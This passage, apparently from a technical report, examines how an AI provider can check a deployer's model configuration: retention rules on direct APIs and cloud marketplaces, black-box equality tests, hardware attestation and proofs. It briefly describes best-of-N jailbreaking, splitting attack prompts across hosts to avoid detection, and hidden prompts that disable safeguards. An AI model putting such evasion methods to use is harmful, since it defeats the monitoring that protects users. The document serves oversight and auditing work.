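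Settings can also weaken safeguards other than refusals. Anthropic adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to text from several models so that others can recognise it as machine-made. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing if the request sets temperature, top_p or top_k (a limit on how many words the model chooses from) to a non-default value. A provider that relies on the watermark would need to check those three fields first.

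Published facts about a safeguard don't always concern the error that matters. Anthropic charges for some of the requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, in three categories where it measures few false positives, including biological harm. This suggests that the classifiers seldom refuse innocent requests in those categories. But the pharmacy's claim depends on how often they let harmful requests through, which the billing policy doesn't show.

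### What a complete log settles for the pharmacy

A provider can fully check the first assumption if it hosts the model, keeps every request and answer, and compares them all with the tested configuration. Either the log records the temperature used for every answer, or the model accepts only one temperature. The provider should still add reasoning effort to the assumption, since checking temperature alone would now pass configurations that it never tested.

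For the second assumption, an exact match shows that the approved prompt was in its field on each request. Finding out whether other parts of the request contradicted the prompt requires the check of meaning, which has its own error rates. The provider's guarantee covers whether the model followed the prompt, and the provider could grade a random sample of the logged answers to see if the rate found in testing still holds.

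Whether the provider can check the third assumption depends on who runs the filter. If the provider runs it, the log can show that the filter examined each answer at the agreed threshold, and what it blocked. If the chain runs it, the filter's activity doesn't appear in the log, and the assumption is no easier for the provider to check than the pharmacist's review, even though both parties would call the filter part of the configuration.

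The provider's log may be complete and still omit some of the pharmacy chain's traffic. The chain could send its night-time questions to a cheaper model from another company, under the same name and logo on its website. Every request in the provider's log would match the tested configuration, but some customers would be talking to a model the provider had never tested.

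## What the provider can see through direct APIs, cloud marketplaces and self-hosted weights

A provider can compare a request with its tested configuration only if it receives the request, and a deployer may buy access to the model from another company. Cloud companies sell access to other firms' models through marketplaces such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. The pharmacy chain could use any of them to send requests with the same system prompt to the same Claude model that Anthropic sells directly. It could also download a model with published weights and run it on its own servers.

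### Six channels compared

Even on its own API, the provider may have agreed to zero data retention, which means that nobody stores prompts and outputs once the model has answered. The table uses Claude Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, for the first five channels because Anthropic has special retention rules for these models. The rules come from Anthropic's *Covered Models* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The cloud entries come from AWS's *Data retention*, Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring documentation and *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* and a Microsoft privacy notice.

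| Channel | Who sees the settings | Who sees prompts and outputs | Who knows the deployer's identity | How long prompts and outputs stay on file | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | At least 30 days | 24 November 2026 (Anthropic) |
| Direct API with zero data retention (authorised organisations only) | Anthropic, while serving the request | Anthropic's automated systems, while serving the request | Anthropic | Not at all, with exceptions | 24 November 2026 (Anthropic) |
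| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | Up to 30 days | 23 November 2026 (AWS) |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google, and until at least August Anthropic | Google | Up to 30 days in the documentation, up to 60 in the contract | Documentation 25 August 2026 (Google Cloud), contract 27 May 2026 (Google Cloud), storage location 23 October 2026 (Anthropic) |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft, which passes contact details to Anthropic | At least 30 days | Hosting 26 November 2026 (Anthropic), retention 24 November 2026 (Anthropic), identity April 2026 (Microsoft) |
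| Self-hosted weights | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer; the provider may have a download record | As long as the deployer likes | True at any date, since it follows from the set-up |

The settings column is an inference. Settings are part of the request, so whoever runs the model can read them. But the retention rules cover prompts and outputs, and none commits the host to storing the temperature or reasoning effort. A host could follow its rule and still be unable to show later which settings produced a particular answer.

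### What zero data retention takes away

A provider's logs of direct API traffic usually cover about a month. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, unless the law or a need to prevent harm requires longer. A provider that wants to show what happened in March has to run its checks and save the results before the March logs are deleted.

Under zero data retention, the provider still reads each request while serving it. It can compare the temperature and system prompt with the tested ones and record the result without keeping the text. Anthropic already retains the output of its safety classifiers under these agreements so that it can enforce its usage policy. Zero data retention would therefore make the pharmacy's first two assumptions only slightly harder to check.

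The provider loses the ability to review past requests and answers. If it discovers that its check of meaning missed a reworded prompt, it can't rerun an improved check on last week's requests. Its staff can't grade a sample of old answers to see how many contained dangerous doses. The provider also can't connect requests that look harmless individually.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. After giving a customer written notice, it can also make a model ineligible for zero data retention for that customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag.

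### The Fable 5 rule and how it changed

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first Covered Models, a category for models that it considers unusually dangerous if misused. The original version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* required at least 30 days' data retention on every platform, including other companies' clouds, and ruled out zero data retention.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Any one of them might look like a clumsy question, but hundreds from one account are easy to recognise if someone has kept them. Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as larger examples.

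The rule changed an arrangement that Bedrock's customers had relied on. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that prompts and outputs for every earlier Bedrock model had stayed inside AWS and the provider never saw them. At the launch, AWS told customers that they had to opt into sharing, and that once they did, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Customers opted in by changing a setting to `provider_data_share`. AWS's *Data retention* stated in June that Fable 5 would run only in this mode and that Anthropic would keep the shared data for up to 30 days.

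Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US government export control directive. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock with the retention rule still in place. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, AWS required a new mode, `aws_review`, in which the provider no longer receives any data. AWS keeps the prompts and outputs instead, and Amazon's own staff may review them. By 23 October, AWS's *Data retention* applied the same requirement to Fable 5 and described the old mode as "legacy". In November, AWS extended the requirement to Fable 5.2.

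Accounts that chose `provider_data_share` in June can keep it, but AWS says it no longer shares any content under that setting. An auditor who read only the setting would wrongly conclude that Anthropic receives the chain's prompts. The setting is better evidence of what the chain permits. AWS refuses Fable requests from accounts that have neither permitted retention nor received an exemption, so an answer from Fable 5.2 shows that the account has permitted retention or is exempt.

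AWS describes human review in two ways. *Data retention* says that AWS may review the data from any request. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood on 4 November, says that automated tools analyse all retained traffic and that people may look at what a classifier has flagged. The second description is more specific and probably closer to what happens, since few companies could pay people to read everything.

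### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Most likely, Google now keeps its cloud customers' Fable 5 data and Anthropic no longer gets a copy. On 25 August, Google Cloud still told customers that Anthropic required them to share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. By 23 October, Anthropic was saying that data retained through Google's platform "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform). Anthropic's statement is two months newer, comes from the company that imposed the requirement and matches the change that AWS made in between. Anthropic's lack of access is less certain here than on Bedrock, because AWS states outright that the provider doesn't receive the content, whereas "stays in GCP" could still allow Anthropic's systems to read it there.

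The retention period on Google Cloud is also unclear. The documentation gives a maximum of 30 days, but the addendum that customers must accept allows Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 60 days. A cautious customer should plan for 60 days because the addendum is the contract.

Anthropic runs the Claude models on Foundry itself, although Foundry looks like the other two marketplaces to a buyer. The Fable models run on Anthropic's own servers. Some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's Azure servers instead, but Anthropic still operates them. Microsoft manages the API endpoint and the billing, and passes customers' contact details and usage volumes to Anthropic. For models that it hosts itself on Foundry, by contrast, Microsoft processes the prompts and outputs and doesn't share them with the model's provider. Knowing that the chain uses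 Foundry therefore isn't enough to establish who sees its requests.

On Foundry, the model field in a request holds a deployment name, which the deployer can choose, so "pharmacy-helper" could stand for any Claude model. Anthropic knows which model it is running, but an auditor who sees only the chain's requests would have to ask.

The Azure-hosted option has also changed. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that content flagged for Anthropic's safety team could leave Azure. It quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, barred Claude on Foundry because of how it handled data. By 26 November, Anthropic said it stores retained content on Azure, including flagged content. Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data still go to Anthropic's own systems.

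### Models with lighter rules

AWS keeps much less for other models. It doesn't retain any traffic for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever mode the account has set. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. Google may log suspicious prompts to its other models for up to 90 days, but customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

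A record of flagged traffic doesn't show what the classifier missed. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of a million requests and reviewers confirm 400 of them. AWS then knows that 60 per cent of the flags were false alarms. The missed cases are among the other 999,000 requests, which AWS no longer has. No one could use the flagged requests to estimate what share of the pharmacy's conversations concern infants either, because the classifier didn't pick them at random.

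The fallback feature combines two sets of rules. In June, AWS said that if a classifier declined a Fable 5 request and the customer retried it on Opus 4.8, the retry followed the rules for Opus 4.8. AWS would keep the declined request but not the answer the customer eventually received. The separate rules AWS published for the two models in November imply the same result.

### The privacy objection and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

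After the June launch, Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, wrote of Bedrock, "The broker is now a passthrough." He thought customers had valued Bedrock because it stood between them and the model companies. According to InfoQ, Anthropic became a sub-processor, another company handling personal data on the customer's behalf, so regulated businesses had to amend agreements and reconsider their legal basis for using the data. InfoQ also reported that American healthcare organisations need a special agreement with companies that handle patient data for them, and that their agreement with AWS might not cover Anthropic. Farris also feared that US authorities could demand European data from Anthropic. Even Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

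These objections apply with some force to a pharmacy. A parent's question about a baby's dose is health information about a child, and the parent may never have heard of Anthropic. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does.

Anthropic replies that it keeps the data for safety and doesn't train on business customers' data without explicit permission. By default, its staff can't read retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

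Although OpenAI and Anthropic compete on this point, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts Anthropic's main premise that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. OpenAI disagrees that the provider has to hold the content. Its alternative, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions while the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't yet confirm that OpenAI's staff never read the content. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper describing the system, but that doesn't prove how the company runs it.

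Anthropic moved in the same direction on 1 September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a customer can store its activity data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to review the content. Anthropic says it developed the scheme with more than 100 customers. The Stack noted that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

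EFS was due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention. On Bedrock this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will again keep all traffic for up to 30 days. AWS says there are plans for the programme to let customers use their own storage and encryption keys, but gives no date. Real-time classifiers apply throughout, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. The exemption covers customers' own internal business applications, so the pharmacy's public website would probably not qualify. However, some products built on Claude can offer the exemption to their own business customers.

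Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if an employee's password has been stolen, and its security staff can recognise unusual activity better than Anthropic can. But if the customer is responsible, sending flags works badly because they go to the organisation that broke the rule. This would happen if the pharmacy chain itself let its doctors prescribe from the model's answers. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to exempt traffic, but its announcement of EFS doesn't make clear whether Anthropic also receives each flag.

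### Checking by the host

On Bedrock, AWS holds the traffic records, and Anthropic knows at most what AWS reports about them. Anthropic can't review a borderline conversation itself or run a better classifier on the same records. A claim in its safety case that "the host reviews traffic for misuse" would rest on a contract and AWS's account of its own work.

The value of such an account depends on how likely the host is to have done the check properly. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a chain is breaking an assumption, and the host has a check that catches 80 per cent of breaches and never raises a false alarm. If the provider is certain that the host ran the check and found nothing, the chance of a breach falls to about 2.2 per cent. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the host never ran it and reported no problems anyway, the chance of a breach falls only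 to about 4.3 per cent. With the same doubt about whether the host ran it, even a perfect check would leave the chance at about 2.7 per cent. Beyond a certain point, the provider gains more from confirming that the check takes place than from improving it.

AWS also designed its review to detect abuse, whereas the pharmacy's assumptions mostly concern settings and ordinary mistakes. A polite conversation at an untested reasoning effort doesn't look like abuse, and neither does a system prompt with one extra line telling the model always to give a dose. The provider would have to ask AWS specifically to check for these things. It has some basis for asking, because AWS says it may look for violations of the model provider's terms as well as its own, and Google's addendum covers contract terms "such as use restrictions". If the provider wrote "nobody may prescribe from the answers" into its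 terms, the host would be entitled to look for breaches, but its classifiers might not be able to recognise them.

Dividing the records between hosts also weakens the original case for keeping them. An attacker could send 300 variations of a prompt, 100 each through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API. If each host raises an alarm at 200 similar requests, none will detect the attack. Anthropic argues that effective detection has to correlate data across time and accounts, but it can't do that across clouds if the hosts don't share any records. The hosts could share just alerts, or fingerprints of suspicious prompts, rather than whole conversations.

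The provider can test a host's review by opening ordinary accounts on the marketplace, sending patterns of requests that the host should flag, and counting how many the host acts on. If the provider sent 60 patterns and the host caught them all, the provider could say with 95 per cent confidence that the host misses fewer than 5 per cent of patterns like those, provided that the host couldn't tell the test accounts from real ones. An independent auditor with access to the host's records could also look for missed cases in real traffic.

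Researchers had proposed this role for cloud companies before Fable 5. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who argued that companies that supply computing power could act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for AI regulation. He adds that nobody had worked out how to extend this from training, where a few large customers run long jobs, to everyday use, where there are huge numbers of small requests. Bedrock's present rules are a working example of record-keeping and enforcement, but a weaker example of verification because AWS's documentation gives no error rates for its review.

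### Why self-hosted weights show the provider nothing

A computer runs a model by loading the file of weights and using them to calculate a response to the text it receives. This needs no connection to the provider. If the pharmacy chain runs a model on its own servers, its software adds the system prompt to the customer's question, applies a temperature and produces the answer, all inside the chain's own network. The provider may have a record that somebody downloaded the file, but not if the chain got its copy from somewhere else.

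A provider could supply software that reports the settings back, but the chain controls the machines, so it can block or falsify the reports, or remove the code that sends them. A licence can require honest reports, but the provider would then be relying on the chain to comply. The chain can also alter the weights. If it fine-tuned the model to sound more confident about doses, the provider would have no way of knowing that the model in use was different from the one it had tested.

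Open-weight models can be exempt from monitoring even on a cloud marketplace. AWS's rule on retaining flagged traffic from OpenAI models exempts four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. AWS gives no reason, but monitoring them would achieve less than monitoring a closed model, since a customer AWS turned away could download the same weights and run them elsewhere. Ansari treats self-hosting as a gap in what his mechanisms cover, most of which rely on a commercial host.

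The pharmacy chain can see the settings, the questions, the answers and, if it asks for them, the customers' names. It could log all of this for as long as the law allows and show the log to an auditor, who would still have to trust that it was complete. The provider can see much less. It can ask about a medicine on the pharmacy's website, like any other customer, and try to infer the model and settings from the answers, or it can ask the chain to install hardware that attests to what is running.

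## Testing or attesting a configuration on someone else's servers

Researchers have developed these two methods, questioning a model from outside and attesting it with hardware, mostly to let customers check whether a commercial host runs the model it advertises, a slightly different case from the pharmacy's.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Two identical copies of a model will often answer the same question differently because each samples its words at random. The checker therefore collects many answers from both the host and a reference copy, and uses a two-sample test to judge whether the two sets came from the same probability distribution. The checker can run the reference copy if the model's weights are published, or use the maker's API instead if the model is closed.

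Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach for hosted models. Their preferred test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average matches within the reference sample) + (average matches within the host's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

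Suppose a question has a one-word answer. The reference copy answers "two" 90 per cent of the time and "one" 10 per cent, while the host's model answers "two" 70 per cent of the time and "one" 30 per cent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two host answers match with probability 0.58, and a reference answer matches a host answer with probability 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the models were identical.

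Small samples fluctuate, so the checker needs to know how large an MMD can arise by chance. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original MMD is higher than 95 per cent of the recalculated ones, the test rejects the host. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. They had watermarked some and quantized others (stored each weight with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run). With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test's median power (its probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 per cent. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when they had fine-tuned the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. The test might therefore detect that a pharmacy chain had fine-tuned its model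 to sound more confident, even if it used unrelated questions.

In the summer of 2024, a test of 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models on one of nine commercial hosts, flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. If all 31 had matched Meta's weights, one or two would probably have been flagged by chance, so most of the 11 must really have differed. Some differed more than an entirely different model would have. The count doesn't show how many hosts deliberately lowered quality to save money, and it is now two years old.

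### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the host for only one answer per prompt and leave most of the work to the reference copy. In their experiments, a test had five steps:

1. Take 100 prompts from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Send each prompt once to the host and 100 times to the reference copy.
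3. Score every answer. For each token, the reference copy ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer made up entirely of the most probable tokens scores 0.
4. For each prompt, find the fraction *r* of reference answers that score lower than the host's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Check whether the 100 values of *r* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

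If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the host has raised the temperature, its model picks improbable words more often and the values of *r* bunch towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

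Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of *r*. With four prompts, the evenly spread values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give an ω² of about 0.02, while four values of 0.9 give about 0.97. The host fails the test if ω² is above roughly 0.46, which again gives a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test on three small open models. For each kind of change, they varied the share of answers from the altered model between 0 and 100 per cent and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that couldn't detect the change would average about 5 per cent, its false-alarm rate.

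| Change to the model | Average power, rank-based test | Average power, MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 4 bits | 39–64% | 21–63% |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| Hidden system prompt that disables safeguards | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Both tests detected hidden prompts well, which is encouraging for the pharmacy's second assumption. But the hidden prompts in the experiment changed the model's whole manner. The line "With customers, always give a dose" would mainly affect answers to questions about doses, so the provider would have to ask many of those questions to detect it.

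The researchers also tested live hosts, and the rank-based test rejected Llama on two commercial hosts in more than 96 per cent of trials. The MMD test rejected Mistral on a third host in every trial, but that host left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21 per cent. The same Llama model run on a different type of graphics processor failed the rank-based test in 9.4 per cent of trials, nearly twice the intended false-alarm rate.

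### Small changes, mixed traffic and honest differences

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, were more pessimistic about tests that use only text. The classifiers they trained to tell a quantized model's answers from the original's were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reported about 98 per cent accuracy in telling different models apart. Cai and colleagues also found that the MMD test's power against 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20 per cent, although Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit quantization. Zhu and colleagues later obtained low figures too, which support Cai and colleagues' finding, but they used fewer and shorter answers than Gao and colleagues had.

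A host can also use the cheaper version for only some requests. When that version supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the MMD test's power fell to about 5 per cent even for a larger model, so passing the test is little evidence that a host isn't doing this. One reason is that the MMD is proportional to the square of the altered share. In the example with one-word answers, using the altered model for a fifth of requests would reduce the MMD from 0.08 to 0.0032.

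More questions help. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number needed as

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where ε is the share of requests that the host diverts to another model, q is the chance that a diverted answer gives it away, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing the substitution. If the host diverts 20 per cent of requests and half of those answers give it away, 30 questions are enough for a 5 per cent risk. If it diverts 1 per cent and a tenth of them give it away, the checker needs about 3,000. In the paper's experiments, the right prompt could expose 4-bit quantization, but which prompt worked depended on the model.

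Some APIs also return the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Cai and colleagues found that these reveal small changes much better than text does, although they vary a little between machines. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor AWS Bedrock provided them, and a pharmacy's website would have no reason to provide them.

Honest differences between hosts cause the opposite error. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that hosts choose their own temperature, cut-offs such as top_p, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. Any of these choices can look like a different model when a host's answers are compared with a single reference copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tries to avoid this by calibrating across many models instead, and needs only one token from each answer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares answers on several prompts and combines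 the results into one statistical verdict, then estimates which substitute the host used and how often. *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, counted both false alarms and correct detections in trials on 16 commercial endpoints.

A test that ignores temperature and the system prompt suits a customer who wants to check that she is getting the model she paid for. It is less useful to the pharmacy's provider, whose assumptions include both settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports experiments in which the test couldn't tell neighbouring temperatures apart, and only a temperature of 0 stood out clearly.

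The provider could design its own test for temperature. If its copy answers a certain question "yes" 80 per cent of the time at temperature 1, it will answer "yes" about 94 per cent of the time at 0.5. About 60 answers would usually be enough to tell the two temperatures apart. However, a reworded system prompt could also raise the share from 80 to 94 per cent, so the provider would know that something had changed but not what.

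Resellers of closed models raise the same problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the MMD test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The test found a difference between one reseller's GPT-5 and the official version on two sets of exam questions. On one of those sets, from a mathematics competition, it found no difference between the official Gemini 2.5 Pro and the version sold by any of the three resellers tested. According to the paper, passing the test covers only the sampled questions.

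Testers also learn almost nothing about rare errors, such as dangerous dosing advice, from a few hundred answers. A dishonest host may recognise test traffic and treat it differently.

### Checks that need the host's cooperation

Model makers have a commercial reason to check how other companies host their models, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI said that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. It responded with the K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends Moonshot's own prompts to a host and compares the model's tool calls with those from the official API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

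Moonshot released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. The first of the verifier's six tests therefore checks that the host enforces the permitted temperature and top_p. The other five, which cover images, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, can't start until the host passes the first.

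Moonshot included the long answers because they reveal damage from quantization that short benchmarks miss. Cai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a standard multiple-choice benchmark, an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8 per cent and the original 78.2 per cent. But thorough testing takes a lot of computing time. Moonshot's full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

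A bad result can have an accidental cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used Moonshot's verifier to debug Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM, a program for running models. The article recommends versions of the model with a corrected chat template, the file that sets how a conversation is formatted for the model. An accidental fault matters as much to the pharmacy's safety claim as a deliberate one, because the customer gets the wrong dose in both cases.

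*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for hosts that will cooperate during set-up but won't open their servers afterwards. Many services show users a short summary of the model's reasoning. The auditor secretly assigns each model a set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the words in a summary and checks whether the count is typical of the advertised model. The method checks only the summary, so a host could have one model write the summary and another write the answer.

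### What the hardware signs

Attestation requires the host's cooperation throughout, because the host has to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the computer. The hardware prevents software outside the TEE, including the owner's administrative software, from reading or changing what is inside. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine this way, and NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors can join the protected area, so the model doesn't have to run on the slower main processor.

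The pharmacy chain could give the provider a signed statement as follows:

1. The provider sends a fresh random number, so that the chain can't reuse an old statement.
2. The hardware has already calculated a hash of the software it loaded into the protected machine. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The protected software then hashes the model's weights and whatever else it is set up to measure.
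3. The processor puts the hashes and the random number into a report. A separate Intel component signs the report with a key that the chain can't reach, and the graphics processor supplies its own signed statement.
4. The provider checks the signatures, using reference information from Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the hashes with those of the configuration it tested.

An auditor or regulator could also carry out the last step, which needs only public keys and the expected hashes. Cai and colleagues note that attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the hardware's manufacturer.

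*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. For a single answer, the signed record contains hashes of the question, the model, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the answer. For a conversation, it also contains a hash of the earlier turns. Neither record lists the temperature separately. The pharmacy chain would have to fix the temperature and the output filter within the measured software or add measurements for them, which the framework allows.

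The abstract of *PAL\*M* reports an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations, but some of the detailed results are higher. In a session of 50 questions, the measurements took up 11.4 per cent of the total time for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.7 per cent for Phi-4-Mini and 3.8 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. For a single question to Llama, they took up 66 per cent and lengthened the run from 15 seconds to 43. Nearly all the extra time went on hashing, which took about as long for one question as for 50. A pharmacy chain that hashed the model once and kept it in protected memory could probably spread the hashing time over thousands of conversations.

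These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also took place inside one. Cai and colleagues measured that overhead separately for Llama 3 8B on an H100. The TEE reduced total output by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15 per cent with one request at a time. Both groups used small models on a single graphics processor, so the overhead for the largest models could be quite different.

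Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory connections, and attacks that extract secrets through side effects of a computation. Excluding physical attacks is fairly reasonable if the pharmacy chain rents its servers from a cloud company, since the chain's staff can't enter the data centre. The exclusion is harder to justify if the servers are in the chain's own back office, because the party under inspection has physical access to the hardware.

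### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would avoid this problem. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, a value that ties the host to one model without revealing the weights. With each answer, the host supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produced that answer to the question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting Intel or NVIDIA, and tampering with the server wouldn't help the host forge one.

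Ansari judges that the proofs for frontier models would need orders of magnitude more time and computing power than is commercially viable. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to verify one step of training VGG11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. That figure is for training, so it is only a rough guide to the resources needed to prove an answer.

In the same study, Ansari rated how close these methods are to practical use.

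| Method | Ansari's rating | Approximate wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model runs in a TEE | Near-term | 2 to 3 years | The hardware is on sale, but the vendors studied don't offer it through their model APIs |
| Signed certificate for every answer | Requires R&D | 5 to 10 years | Research exists, but no production version |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Requires R&D | 5 to 10 years | Proofs cost too much for large models |

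Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as of May 2026, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports an agreement score (weighted kappa) of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The unweighted score is 0.53. With only seven items, neither number is precise, so the ratings are best read as one researcher's informed judgement with a light check.

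The rating for certificates looks a little pessimistic. The record that *PAL\*M* produces for a single answer is close to such a certificate, and the prototype runs on hardware that anyone can buy, but it has run only small models. Ansari's ratings also concern the big commercial hosts. A pharmacy chain that runs its own servers could buy the equipment now, without waiting for AWS to add a feature.

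### What a valid signature leaves open

If the hashes match, the provider knows that the protected machine had loaded the configuration the provider tested, so the provider's laboratory results apply to that machine as far as the configuration is concerned. A match is better evidence than a two-sample test, which yields only a probability and may not show which setting has changed.

But the signature proves only which text and code are loaded, not that they are safe. If the approved prompt doesn't mention that some children's medicines come in two strengths, every correctly attested server will run a prompt that lacks this information.

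The signature also covers only the machine that produced it, so the chain could still send half its customers to another machine. Test questions sent through the public website might expose this, since they go wherever customers' questions go, but the test is statistical and can give wrong results. Alternatively, the customer's browser could display only answers that come with a signed record. But the chain writes the website's code, so somebody would have to check that code too.

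## How long a verified configuration stays verified

If the pharmacy chain's server passes attestation at 9 a.m., the provider knows what the server was running at that time. But somebody at the chain may edit the system prompt at 10, and customers ask questions all day. Computer security calls this the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between verifying a condition and relying on it, during which the condition can change.

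In the classic example, a program with administrator privileges saves text to a file for an ordinary user. It checks that the user is allowed to write to the file, then opens it and writes. Between the check and the opening, the user replaces the file with a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another file, here the system's password file. The program follows the link and overwrites the passwords, which the user could not have done directly. The check was correct when the program made it, but it was out of date a fraction of a second later. One repair is to open the file first and then check the opened file, which the user can no longer swap.

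An auditor might check a deployment's configuration in January, and a customer might ask the model a question in March. If the configuration changes in between, the cause is usually routine work rather than an attempt to exploit the gap.

### Who changes the configuration

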